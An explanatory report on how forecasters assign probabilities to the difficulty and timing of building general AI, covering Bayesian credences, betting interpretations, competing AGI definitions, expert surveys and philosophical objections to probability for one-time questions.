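# Assigning Probabilities to the Difficulty of Building General AI

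## What is being estimated, and what a credence is

People who estimate how hard general artificial intelligence is to build assign probabilities to how much work, computing power or new insight it takes to make a machine that can do most or all of the cognitive work people do. Researchers, company executives and professional forecasters have offered estimates for decades, usually as a percentage or as the year by which they think success is as likely as not. Their estimates differ widely, partly because they interpret the evidence differently and partly because they are estimating different things under the same name.

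Physicists faced a question of this kind in early 1939. Chemists in Germany had just found that a uranium nucleus splits in two when it absorbs a neutron. If the split also released neutrons, these could split more nuclei in a chain reaction, which could drive a power plant or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist then in New York, wanted his colleagues to keep the idea from the Germans. He asked Isidor Rabi of Columbia University to tell this to Enrico Fermi, who replied "Nuts!" Szilard and Rabi went to ask Fermi what he meant. Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" that the split released neutrons and that someone could then make a chain reaction. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and when Fermi said ten percent, Rabi answered that ten percent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it."

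The story comes from Szilard's posthumous *Reminiscences* (1968), and the exact words depend on his memory. By his account, nobody in the room found it odd to put a number on an unsettled point of physics, or disputed the number. Rabi objected only to Fermi dismissing it.

It is harder to say what the ten percent was a probability of, because Fermi had mentioned both the release of neutrons in fission and a chain reaction. Szilard and Walter Zinn settled the first question in an afternoon. Szilard borrowed $2,000, rented a gram of radium, and on March 3 they saw the neutrons. The chain reaction took until December 1942. Szilard and Fermi believed for a while that uranium in water would work, until a visiting physicist, George Placzek, told them that the water would absorb too many neutrons, and Szilard turned to graphite. If one physicist had given ten percent to "fission releases neutrons"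 and another had given ten percent to "a working reactor within four years", they would have been estimating different things with the same number.

### Possibility, effort and date

Estimates about general AI conflate three questions: whether anyone can build it, how much effort that takes, and when it will arrive.

Nuclear physics again has an example of the confusion. Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the controlled production of nuclear energy as "moonshine". According to Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1*, he limited the remark to "the means at present at our disposal" and to what physicists knew at the time. That makes it a claim about effort, although "moonshine" alone sounds like a claim that controlled production was impossible. Nobody then knew how to do it, but Rutherford left open that somebody might find a way.

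For general AI, possibility is probably the easiest of the three. A human brain does general cognitive work on about 20 watts, so at least one physical system can do it. This is an existence proof, which shows that something is possible but not how to build it or how much effort that would take. A sceptic can still hold that brains do something no computer can copy, but most published numbers concern effort and dates rather than possibility.

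In this report, a difficulty question is about how much work, computing power or new insight a given kind of AI requires. These inputs are hard to convert into one another. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers from the fall of 2023. One question asked respondents to imagine that only half as much of some input had been available over the past decade. Respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed progress most, and that halving researcher effort or progress in algorithms would have slowed it least. But they gave every input a substantial share, so an estimate that counts only chips or only researchers is incomplete.

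To get from effort to a date, a forecaster has to add a prediction about investment. Take some invented numbers. Suppose general AI needs a training run (the long computation in which a model learns from data) 1,000 times larger than any so far, and suppose that growing budgets and cheaper chips let the leading developer quadruple its largest run every year. Five years of quadrupling give a factor of 4⁵ = 1,024, so the date is five years off. If investors lose patience and the growth slows to a doubling each year, the same requirement takes ten years, since 2¹⁰ is also 1,024. In general

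years to wait = log R ÷ log g,

where R is the required increase and g is the yearly growth factor. With a requirement of one million and quadrupling every year, the wait is again ten years. Two people can therefore name the same year while one of them thinks the problem a thousand times harder than the other does.

Forecasters do this in practice with models that *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) calls compute-centric. The review, from the research organization RAND, largely assumes in its own analysis that investment keeps growing, and it lists tighter credit, a public backlash and a technical plateau among the things that could end the growth.

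Survey questions can tie effort to dates less obviously. Grace and colleagues told respondents that a task counts as "feasible" once one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to. A respondent who answers "2035" is predicting when the remaining work would first take such a lab less than a year, whether or not any lab ever does it.

A forecast date can also refer to different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the point when a capability first exists, perhaps only inside the company that developed it, from its wide deployment and its measurable effects on the economy. In American manufacturing, for example, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the first electric motors. So a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 can both be right. The difficulty of building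 general AI directly affects only when the capability first exists.

### Credence, chance and evidence

Fermi's ten percent was a credence, which is a person's degree of belief in a claim, written as a number from 0 to 1. A chance is a probability that belongs to a physical process, whatever anyone believes about it. For example, a radium atom has a definite chance of decaying within the next year, which a physicist can measure by counting decays in a large sample. In January 1939, it was already a fact that splitting uranium releases neutrons, so the ten percent described how much Fermi knew about it.

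Most questions about difficulty are like this. The smallest training run that would suffice for some kind of AI, using the best method anyone could find, is a fixed quantity that people are uncertain about. Questions about dates are more mixed, because dates also depend on budgets, wars and decisions that nobody has made yet. Some philosophers and statisticians doubt that a credence about a one-time technical question means anything, but both sides of that dispute use the same vocabulary.

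A prior is the credence someone holds before considering a given piece of evidence. A forecaster can base a prior on a reference class, which is a set of past cases they treat as similar enough to supply a starting frequency. If 10 of 50 comparable engineering projects met their goal, the forecaster might start with a 20% credence that the next one will.

Evidence then moves the prior by way of the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, is simplest in odds, where a credence p becomes p ÷ (1 − p):

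new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose the project runs a pilot test. Projects that will eventually succeed pass the pilot 60% of the time, and projects that will fail pass it 20% of the time, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 3. The prior of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying by 3 gives odds of 3 to 4, a credence of 3/7, or about 43%. If the project fails the pilot, the likelihood ratio is 40% over 80%, or one half. The odds then fall to 1 to 8, and the credence drops to about 11%.

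Before the test, the outsider should give a pass a 28% probability. The outsider's credences after a pass and after a fail, weighted by the probability of each result, average to the 20% they started with. Someone who expects next year's news to raise their credence on average should raise it now.

Nobody disputes this arithmetic. The disagreements about AI are over which past projects belong in the reference class and how probable a given breakthrough would have been if general AI were still a long way off.

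### What counts as AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, loosely, AI that does most or all cognitive work at least as well as people, but definitions vary a great deal. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, quote this as one of many definitions that they think mainly serve the interests of the organizations offering them. Readers who don't share that suspicion still have to decide what "most" means and whether to measure work by tasks, hours or wages.

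*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tries to make AGI measurable. It defines AGI as an AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a ..." It takes ten broad abilities from the psychology of human intelligence, weights each at 10%, and scores models on tests adapted from those psychologists give people. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, with long-term memory storage a conspicuous failure. The definition requires parity across all ten abilities, so strength in mathematics cannot make up for a missing memory, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of AGI definitions, concludes that the 2025 systems do not pass.

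ARC Prize, a foundation that builds reasoning tests, instead defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, requires AGI to have all the cognitive abilities of the human mind.

Surveys of experts ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a term whose meaning has also changed. In Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), based on a survey run in 2012 and 2013, it meant machines that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human." The median respondent gave even odds of it by around 2040 to 2050. Grace and colleagues use a much more demanding definition, which has been the usual one since. In their survey, HLMI arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human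 workers," whether or not anyone adopts them. Their combined forecast in 2023 reached 50% in 2047, so the two surveys produced similar years for very different machines. When asked about all occupations instead of all tasks, the 2023 respondents reached 50% only in 2116, though wording may explain much of the gap. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, from AI Futures Project, uses a third definition, which requires AI to be better than humans at every cognitive task but leaves out manual work. The median among that project's forecasters was 2030.

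### Whether anyone has built it yet

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Stratechery in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that "we're into the AGI era now" and that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold. On September 6, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived." Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the industry's claims, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions." Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* recounts the exchange and agrees with Huang that AGI is here, though it rates the quality as low. Marcus had a point about definitions, because neither Huang nor Brockman named a test and the field has no generally accepted one, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of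 AGI* (2026) notes.

Whether anyone has built AGI as of December 2026 depends on the definition. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), that AGI came years ago with the first large language models, because a system that has mastered language can take on an open-ended range of tasks. Two pioneers of the field, Joscha Bach and Ben Goertzel, were unpersuaded. Bach objects that a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do from far less reading, and Goertzel finds that Astra does things faster than he can but lacks a creative spark. Hassabis, who uses a more demanding definition, said in October that AGI was still two to three years away, down from three to five earlier in the year, according to the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026).

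Whether Astra counts as AGI is least clear under ARC Prize's definition. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games with no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. With software adapted to OpenAI's models, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. Its best score was 62.7% on the standard setup, which ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to handle. The foundation called the result a major milestone but declined to call the model AGI, partly because the games, unlike the world, have fixed rules and definite endings.

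HLMI as Grace and colleagues define it does not exist. One of the tasks in their survey was installing the electrical wiring in a new house, which a language model cannot do unaided. The definition also requires machines to do the work "more cheaply" than people. The run in which Astra beat the human testers on 96% of levels cost $17,332. ARC Prize paid its testers roughly $13 per game attempted and another $5 per game completed, so the same money would have paid people for close to a thousand completed games.

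AI progress has answered a good part of the difficulty question. Language models, scaled up and given further training, turned out to be enough for research-level mathematics and for learning unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people need, so we no longer have to estimate whether such machines are within reach. Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, according to the OpenAI figures that AGI Society cites. In the spring, Brockman told Big Technology, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that the debate over how far text models can go was "definitively answered" and that they would go all the way to AGI. This is a forecast from a company that has bet on those models. We still don't know how much more effort it would take to make a machine that learns from as little data as a person does, copes with physical work in unpredictable places,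 or does every job for less than a human wage. We also don't know whether more of the same methods would be enough.

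## Whether a one-time technical question can have a probability

A frequentist defines a probability as the share of repeated trials in which something happens. A casino can check that a roulette wheel is fair by spinning it a few thousand times and counting. But we will get only one answer to whether more of the current methods will be enough for HLMI, and nobody can rerun the history of computing to see how often it would have come out the other way. To a frequentist, therefore, "a 30% chance that current methods are enough" means nothing.

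In Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist* (2024), the statistician David Spiegelhalter describes a demonstration that shows why many people disagree. He asks someone for the probability that a coin will land heads, and they readily say one half. Then he flips the coin, looks at it, covers it and asks again. Most people hesitate and then repeat "one half", although the outcome is now fixed and they just haven't seen it. Fermi's ten percent also expressed a lack of knowledge rather than randomness. So does a credence about how much computing power general AI requires, although in that case nobody knows the answer yet.

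### Credences as betting rates

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician, and Bruno de Finetti, an Italian actuary, independently worked out in the 1920s what such a number could mean. Ramsey wrote his paper in 1926, but it appeared only in 1931, after his death and after de Finetti had published. Donald Gillies sets out both versions in *The subjective theory* (2000). Ramsey defined the strength of a belief, or credence, as "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it", and he proposed to measure this with bets. He thought people bet all the time, since anyone who walks to the station is betting that a train will run. He rejected the idea that a credence is the strength of a feeling, because people feel almost nothing about the things they are surest of. Gillies, for example, is sure that his slice of bread won't poison him but has no feelings about it.

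In de Finetti's procedure, a psychologist asks Mr B for a number q and then picks a stake S. Mr B pays q × S and receives S if the event happens. The psychologist may pick a negative stake, which puts Mr B on the other side of the bet, so he has to name q without knowing which side he will be on. If he believes the probability is 30% but says 40%, she can sell him an overpriced bet, and if he says 20%, she can buy an underpriced one from him. It is therefore safest for him to say what he believes. De Finetti used to have his students name betting rates for Italian football matches, and he invited the porter to join in. The porter nearly always did best, because he knew the most about football.

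The American statistician Leonard Savage extended the idea in 1954 from bets to choices in general. A questioner could offer someone a choice between $100 if HLMI exists by 2040 and $100 if they draw a red ball from an urn in which 30 of the 100 balls are red. If the person prefers the first prize, their credence in HLMI by 2040 is above 30%, and the questioner can estimate it more precisely by changing the number of red balls and repeating the offer. The person can choose without knowing any past frequencies.

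Ramsey and de Finetti argued that these numbers should obey the laws of probability because anyone whose numbers break those laws will accept a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that loses money whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the simplest case, a person with a credence of 0.51 in a claim and 0.51 in its negation. This person will pay $1.02 for two tickets, one on the claim and one on its negation, of which exactly one pays $1.

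Forecasters can make the same mistake with dates, where it is harder to notice. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that HLMI arrives before 2035, 30% that it arrives from 2035 to 2049, and 50% that it arrives before 2050. A bookmaker sells her a ticket on each of the two shorter periods for $30, and she sells him a ticket on "before 2050" for $50. She is now down $10. Each ticket pays $100 if HLMI arrives in its period. If HLMI arrives before 2050, she collects $100 on one of her tickets and owes the bookmaker $100 on his. If it arrives later or never, no ticket pays. She loses $10 in every case, though she thought each price was fair.

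In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the combined forecast for when machines could do every occupation was decades later than the one for when they could do every task. Occupations consist of tasks, so a single person who held both views would be open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. The survey doesn't show that any respondent was inconsistent in this way, because different respondents answered the two questions.

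Credences that obey the laws of probability are called "coherent", and John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved separately in 1955 that nobody can make a Dutch book of this basic kind against them. An incoherent forecaster can refuse to bet. She might even profit, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, because the same prices guarantee her a gain if the bookmaker takes the other side. So losing money can't be what is wrong with incoherence. Ramsey and de Finetti both regarded it as a kind of inconsistency, which seems right, because the forecaster above values the same thing at $60 when she buys it in two pieces and at $50 when she sells it whole.

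### What bets leave undecided

Coherence rules out very little. One person can give HLMI by 2050 a credence of 1% and another 99%, and both can be coherent. Spiegelhalter remarks that he would be a poor judge of probability if he were 99.9% certain that he could fly off his roof. The laws of probability allow that credence as long as his other credences fit with it. The objection to it comes from what people know about falling. Similarly, a Dutch book can be made against a forecaster whose numbers for 2035 and 2050 are inconsistent, but it gives no reason to start at 1% rather than 99%.

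A betting rate also requires that someone can settle the bet. If two people had bet in 2024 on "AGI by the end of 2026", Jensen Huang would now declare a winner, but Gary Marcus would first ask how the bet defined AGI. More precise wording helps with bets on dates, but some claims about difficulty can't be settled this way. Gillies holds that bets can't measure belief in a universal scientific law. A single counterexample would lose a bet on the law, but no number of confirmations would win it. The same is true of a bet that "nobody can train a general AI with less than this much computing power", because one success with less would refute the claim, but no run of failures would prove that such a method doesn't exist. People can settle a bet that some company will do it within a given budget by 2035, but the outcome depends on investors as well as on the difficulty.

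Money itself may also change its value. Suppose someone has a credence of 50% in general AI by 2035 and expects to be rich in that case, so that an extra dollar would be worth only half as much to them. They bet at a rate q for each dollar of stake and settle up in 2035. Winning brings 1 − q dollars at half value and losing costs q dollars at full value, so the bet is fair when

½ × (1 − q) = q,

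which gives q = 1/3. This person believes 50% and bets at 33%. De Finetti kept the stakes small so that nobody would bet differently for fear of ruin, but small stakes don't help when every dollar changes in value. Prices in betting markets on AGI are for this reason an imperfect guide to what the bettors believe.

De Finetti's view allows coherent people to disagree this widely. He opened his *Theory of Probability* with the sentence "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST". Costa (2026), in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said “Probability Does Not Exist”*, responds to Spiegelhalter's reading of that line and argues that de Finetti denied only that probability is an objective property of the world. On de Finetti's view, two forecasters who give general AI by 2035 credences of 20% and 60% have different evidence or weigh it differently, and neither is closer to a true probability, because there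 isn't one. He also considered exact credences a useful fiction, like a length given to more decimals than the ruler supports, and some of his successors prefer to state a range.

### Uncertainty without a number

In 1921, Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes each argued that some uncertainty has no numerical probability, a history that Svetlova and van Elst (2012) trace in *How is non-knowledge represented in economic theory?* Knight accepted probabilities calculated from symmetry, as with dice, and probabilities counted from records, as with fire insurance. He called both of these "risk". Everything else he called "uncertainty", where people can only make "estimates" and "there is no valid basis of any kind for classifying instances." Keynes took probability to be a logical relation between evidence and a conclusion, and he held that many of these relations have no numerical value. In 1937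 he wrote "We simply do not know" about such matters as the price of copper twenty years ahead and the obsolescence of a new invention.

Forecasts of general AI mix Knight's categories. Forecasters can base predictions about the price of computing power on decades of records, but a prediction of how many ideas are still missing, if any, looks much more like what Knight called an estimate.

Ramsey replied to Keynes that he could not perceive these logical relations and suspected that nobody else could, since people agree so little about them. Savage's theory gives the more practical answer that people have to choose even when they can't justify a number. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a training run that will return $40 billion if it works and nothing if it fails. If the managers care only about expected profit, they are acting on a credence of at least 25%, even if they insist that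 the uncertainty is immeasurable.

This doesn't refute Knight. Svetlova and van Elst note that Savage's model takes credences as given and doesn't address where they come from. Knight's objection was that they have no sound basis. The managers may be unable to avoid acting as if they had a credence, yet still have no good reason to choose 25% over 15%. Daniel Ellsberg also showed in 1961 that people often prefer to bet on an urn whose mix of balls they know over one whose mix they don't, so their choices need not fit a single probability.

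The blogger Scott Alexander thinks a credence expresses how someone weighs the possible outcomes against each other, not how much they know. His *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024) gives 50% to heads on a fair coin, on a coin with an unknown bias, and on a mystery process whose outcomes somebody has arbitrarily labelled heads and tails. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence lies behind the number can ask, just as they can ask a philosopher and a teenager who both say they aren't sure whether God exists.

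Alexander also holds that someone with zero knowledge of whether AI can destroy the world should say 50%. This is the weakest part of his case. By the same rule, a totally ignorant person would give 50% to HLMI arriving before 2035, 50% to it arriving from 2035 to 2049, and 50% to it arriving later or never. These credences add up to 150%, so a bookmaker can sell them three tickets for a total of $150, of which only one pays $100. Ben Chugg and Vaden Masrani, who go through Alexander's arguments in their podcast episode *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability* (2024), single out his use of 50% as "insane". But Alexander says that nobody is totally ignorant, and people who balk at 50% do so because they know relevant things, such as that most technologies have not destroyed the world. He can therefore drop the rule about total ignorance without giving up the rest of his case.

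Following this rule only halfway can also lead to large errors. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous writer titotal imagines a man named Ed who knows nothing about supervolcanoes. Asked whether Yellowstone will have a giant eruption in the next 50 years, Ed says 5%, because anything lower would seem arrogant. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so Ed's answer is about 700 times too high.

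### Similar cases, theory and track record

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, don't object in principle to assigning probabilities to one-time events. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they object to governments acting on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They argue that a forecaster who wants to convince a sceptic can point to similar past cases, deduce the number from a theory, or ask the sceptic to trust their judgement, and they think all three fail for extinction. Some, but not all, of their reasons also apply to the difficulty of building general AI.

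Car insurers can estimate probabilities well from past cases, even though their estimates might change by 20% depending on which drivers they compare. Past cases are less useful in politics, where a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from a treaty or a forced currency conversion. For extinction by AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone can develop superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

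The first half of that reply is about difficulty, but difficulty has better reference classes than extinction does, because people have pursued many ambitious research goals and recorded which ones they reached and when. A forecaster still has to decide whether general AI resembles the transistor, which worked, or a cheap fusion power plant, which nobody has yet built. Forecasters can therefore still disagree widely, though less than they could if there were no past cases.

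Defenders of forecasting also point out that people can learn from news without having a good reference class. On Metaculus, a site where people post and update forecasts, the combined probability of a Russian invasion of Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% on January 28 and 70% on February 11. The invasion began on February 24. One success proves little, since a crowd that overreacts to all news would have looked just as good. But the example does show how a number can be useful without similar past cases. The statement "it might happen" would have been true on all three dates, and would not have shown that forecasters thought an invasion was becoming more likely.

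A good enough theory can replace past cases in estimating a probability. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact that wiped out a civilization, but they have records of thousands of small impacts, which show how frequency falls as energy rises. Physicists can estimate from nuclear test data how much energy it would take to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Combining the two gives a probability for an impact that large. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing comparable for AI. Their example is an estimate of how hard AGI is to build, in which forecasters assume that AGI needs about as much computation as a human brain and then assume a figure for the brain. They call these assumptions "far more tenuous" than the ones about asteroids.

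This criticism applies fully here, and good data would not necessarily remove it. titotal takes a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, in which the number of deaths follows a neat statistical curve, and extends the curve to an attack that kills the whole human population. This gives a probability of 3 in a billion over 50 years. The data cover three factors of ten and the extension covers another seven, so a slight bend in the curve would change the answer a thousandfold. Forecasters take the same kind of risk when they extrapolate from the performance of today's models to a training run far larger than any so far, and the risk grows the further they extrapolate.

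The remaining basis for a probability is judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor describe subjective probabilities as "feelings dressed up as numbers". They cite the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other. The median expert gave extinction by AI before 2100 a probability of 3%, and the median superforecaster 0.38%. A quarter of the experts gave 12% or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave practically zero. A later survey by the organizers, which titotal recounts, makes such numbers look even less reliable. Members of the public put the probability at 2% when they answered in percent, but at 1 in 30 million when they saw examples of rare events and had to complete "1 in X".

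Alexander responds that some people are demonstrably good at estimating the probabilities of one-time events. When Samotsvety, a group of top forecasters, gives an American president a 17% chance of impeachment, that number has properties that 38% would not. Events to which the group gives 17% happen about 17% of the time, other skilled forecasters arrive at similar figures, and an oil trader who relied on the number would do better than one who guessed. Alexander sees no reason to deny that 17% is the chance of impeachment, though he offers to call it "shmrobability" if anyone objects to the word "probability".

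Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters can be skilled at predicting politics but doubt that the skill transfers to other subjects. If a forecaster with a brilliant record on elections announced that aliens would land within a year, we wouldn't start preparing. They also argue mathematically that very small probabilities can't be tested. Suppose forecaster F always reports the true probability of an event, and G does the same but never reports less than 1%. F is better, but the difference would take too long to detect.

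Suppose that the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let ε be G's floor of 0.01. The two forecasters differ only on events with probabilities below ε, which make up a fraction ε of the total, and they differ only slightly on those. F's average advantage is on the order of ε² under the logarithmic scoring rule, which grades a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. It is on the order of ε³ under the Brier score, which uses the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome. The scores have a variance of about 0.1 from chance, so after N events the noise in the average is around √(0.1/N). For the advantage to stand out from the noise, N has to be on the order of 1/ε⁴, or a hundred million forecasts, under the logarithmic rule and 1/ε⁶, or a trillion, under the Brier score.

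These figures assume that F and G forecast different events. If they forecast the same events, most of the luck cancels out, and roughly 100,000 events would be enough. Nobody has a record that long either, so the argument still applies to extinction.

This objection does not apply to most difficulty questions, because their probabilities are not tiny. If 30 independent AI milestones each have an even chance of being reached on time, a forecaster who says 50% every time has a 95% chance of a better Brier score than one who says 20% every time. Real milestones aren't independent, since one advance in training can take a model past several at once, so in practice more than 30 are needed. But a person can still collect such a record within a few years, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree that skill at forecasting some milestones is evidence of skill at forecasting others.

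Narayanan and Kapoor object to how forecasting questions define milestones. In 2024, more than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus gave a combined 96% probability to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number but thought it meant very little, because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, and exam results don't even predict whether AI will replace workers. This objection weakens difficulty estimates more than their others do. The questions people can settle are narrower than the one they care about, so a tested record on the narrow questions supports a credence about general AI only to the extent that the two are connected.

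Narayanan and Kapoor's standard of proof also depends on who uses the number. A government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, and a credence alone does not provide any. A laboratory choosing between two research projects owes nobody such an explanation, and they allow that forecasts may help private decision makers.

### Whether anyone can predict an idea nobody has had

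Karl Popper raised a more radical objection in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He argued that nobody can scientifically predict the future growth of scientific knowledge, because anyone who could say today what people will discover tomorrow would have discovered it today. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre later illustrated this with a Stone Age man who predicts the invention of the wheel and, in explaining to a friend what a wheel is, invents it. The physicist David Deutsch took up the argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), where he dismisses as "prophecy" claims about the effects of knowledge that nobody has created yet. If general AI depends on a missing idea, predicting when it will arrive would seem to require already having that idea.

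The argument is sound for the content of a discovery, but it doesn't rule out predicting that someone will solve a problem. A programmer who starts computing the billionth digit of π can be almost sure that she will know it by tonight, while giving each of the ten possible digits a probability of 10%. Deutsch could fairly object that she already has the method, so the computer creates no new ideas. Fermi, however, had no method in January 1939, and he could still say that a chain reaction was unlikely but possible. Anyone who funds research makes similar judgements when they pay for answers they don't have and turn down projects they consider hopeless.

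Deutsch also maintains that probability doesn't apply here, because the growth of knowledge is not a random process like the fall of dice. That would be a good objection to calling the number a chance, but not to calling it a credence. A credence requires only that we don't know the answer, as with the coin under Spiegelhalter's hand, which isn't random either.

The argument is partly right. A forecaster who doesn't know what the missing idea is can't break the path to it into steps and add up the work. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as how long people took to solve other problems that seemed similar from the outside, which usually supports a credence spread over many years. The same ignorance also counts against being sure that general AI is a century away. Deutsch himself estimated the difficulty in a 2012 essay for the magazine *Aeon*, where he wrote that the field had made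 no progress in six decades and that a single idea might be all it lacked, though it would have to be one of the best ideas ever.

Critical rationalists, who follow Popper, have a procedure that is supposed to make credences unnecessary. As Masrani describes it in *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, people propose ideas, criticize them, and act on the idea that survives, going through more rounds for more important decisions. If several ideas survive, they continue until one is left. A research director with a budget deadline may not have time to do that. If two approaches have survived, she has to divide the money between them, and how she divides it reveals something about how likely she thinks each is to work.

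### Fixed facts that nobody has worked out

Part of the difficulty question resembles a question in mathematics. Given a test that a computer can mark, a maximum program length and a maximum number of operations, either some program within those limits passes the test or none does. Running every such program would in principle settle the question, but there are too many to run. Even programs of only 1,000 bits number 2¹⁰⁰⁰, far more than the atoms in the observable universe. For purely mental work, the answer is as fixed as a digit of π, though tests like wiring a house also depend on the physical world.

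Probability theorists disagree about whether a fact that is already determined but unknown can have a probability between 0 and 1. Eric-Jan Wagenmakers's *Probability Does Not Exist (Part III)* compares two of their views. De Finetti thought it could. He wrote that if someone has to guess the numbers in a table, it makes no difference whether they are random or are the 2,001st to 3,000th digits of π, as long as the person doesn't know them. The British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys denied that the 10,000th digit of *e* has a probability of 0.1 of being a 5. He argued that the probability is 0 or 1, even if nobody knows which, because the rules of mathematics already determine the digit.

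Wagenmakers sides with de Finetti. He asks why Jeffreys would take all of mathematics as given when judging a digit, but not all of physics when judging a coin toss. It is a good question, because complete knowledge of physics would settle the toss too. Wagenmakers and Quentin Gronau have also measured how strongly the first 100 million digits of π support the conjecture that all ten digits occur equally often. Nobody has proved the conjecture, but the evidence can still raise or lower a person's credence in it.

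Standard probability theory does support Jeffreys. It gives every logical truth a credence of 1, so a coherent person already knows all of mathematics. Savage himself saw that this was absurd, since someone betting on a remote digit of π would have to calculate it to obey his theory, even if the calculation cost more than the prize. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that when a person has no idea whether a statement is a logical truth, it may be more reasonable to assign it 0.5 rather than 1, even though, if it is one, only 1 is safe from a Dutch book. But the bookmaker would have to know the answer, and for general AI no such bookmaker exists.

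In *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967), Ian Hacking proposed a repair that applies coherence only to what a person has worked out. A statement stays possible for her until she finds out that it is false, so she may give 10% to each candidate for the digit, and she can learn from calculation much as she does from observation. On this account, a researcher can change her credence about the difficulty of general AI without a new experiment, by thinking through a consequence she had missed.

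Scott Garrabrant and colleagues gave the idea a mathematical form in *Logical Induction* (2016). They imagine a market in mathematical statements, where a share pays $1 if the statement is true and the prices serve as credences. Traders have limited computing time, so they can't exploit every logical error. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can set prices so that no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount of money. If no fast method predicts certain digits of π, the program learns to price each possibility at about 10 cents. If a simple procedure generates a series of theorems, the program learns to price them close to $1, often long before it could prove them one by one.

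This program is a precise counterexample to the idea that one must already have a result to expect it. But it is far too slow to use, and its guarantees apply only in the long run. They don't limit how inaccurate the probability it assigns to a particular statement may be today, so nobody can derive a credence about general AI from it.

Mathematicians and computer scientists have opinions about unproved statements. William Gasarch of the University of Maryland has polled them three times about P versus NP, the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. In 2002, 61% thought the answer was no. The figure rose to 83% in 2012 and 88% in 2019, when it was 99% among respondents he counted as experts. Gasarch also asked when someone would settle the question, and people gave dates.

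These percentages measure how many people gave each answer, not how confident they were. Someone who is 55% sure that the answer is no counts the same as someone who is 99% sure. If everyone in the field were 55% sure, the poll result would be 100% "no".

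## A single number or a range, and what each means for a decision

A 50% credence can rest on a lot of evidence or almost none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a coin that landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses with an untossed coin of unknown bias. A person could give heads 50% in both cases and still prefer to bet on the tested coin. Some philosophers conclude that a belief based on little evidence should be a range of probabilities, called an imprecise credence. Others keep the single number and also state how easily new evidence would change it. Forecasters of general AI have the same choice, and it can affect how people should act on their forecasts.

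### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. When people can win a prize by betting on red or betting on blue, many choose red. When the choice is between "not red" and "not blue", many choose "not red", because they know exactly 60 marbles would win.

No single set of probabilities r, b and y for the three colours fits both choices. Preferring red to blue implies r > b, but preferring "not red" to "not blue" implies b + y > r + y, and so b > r.

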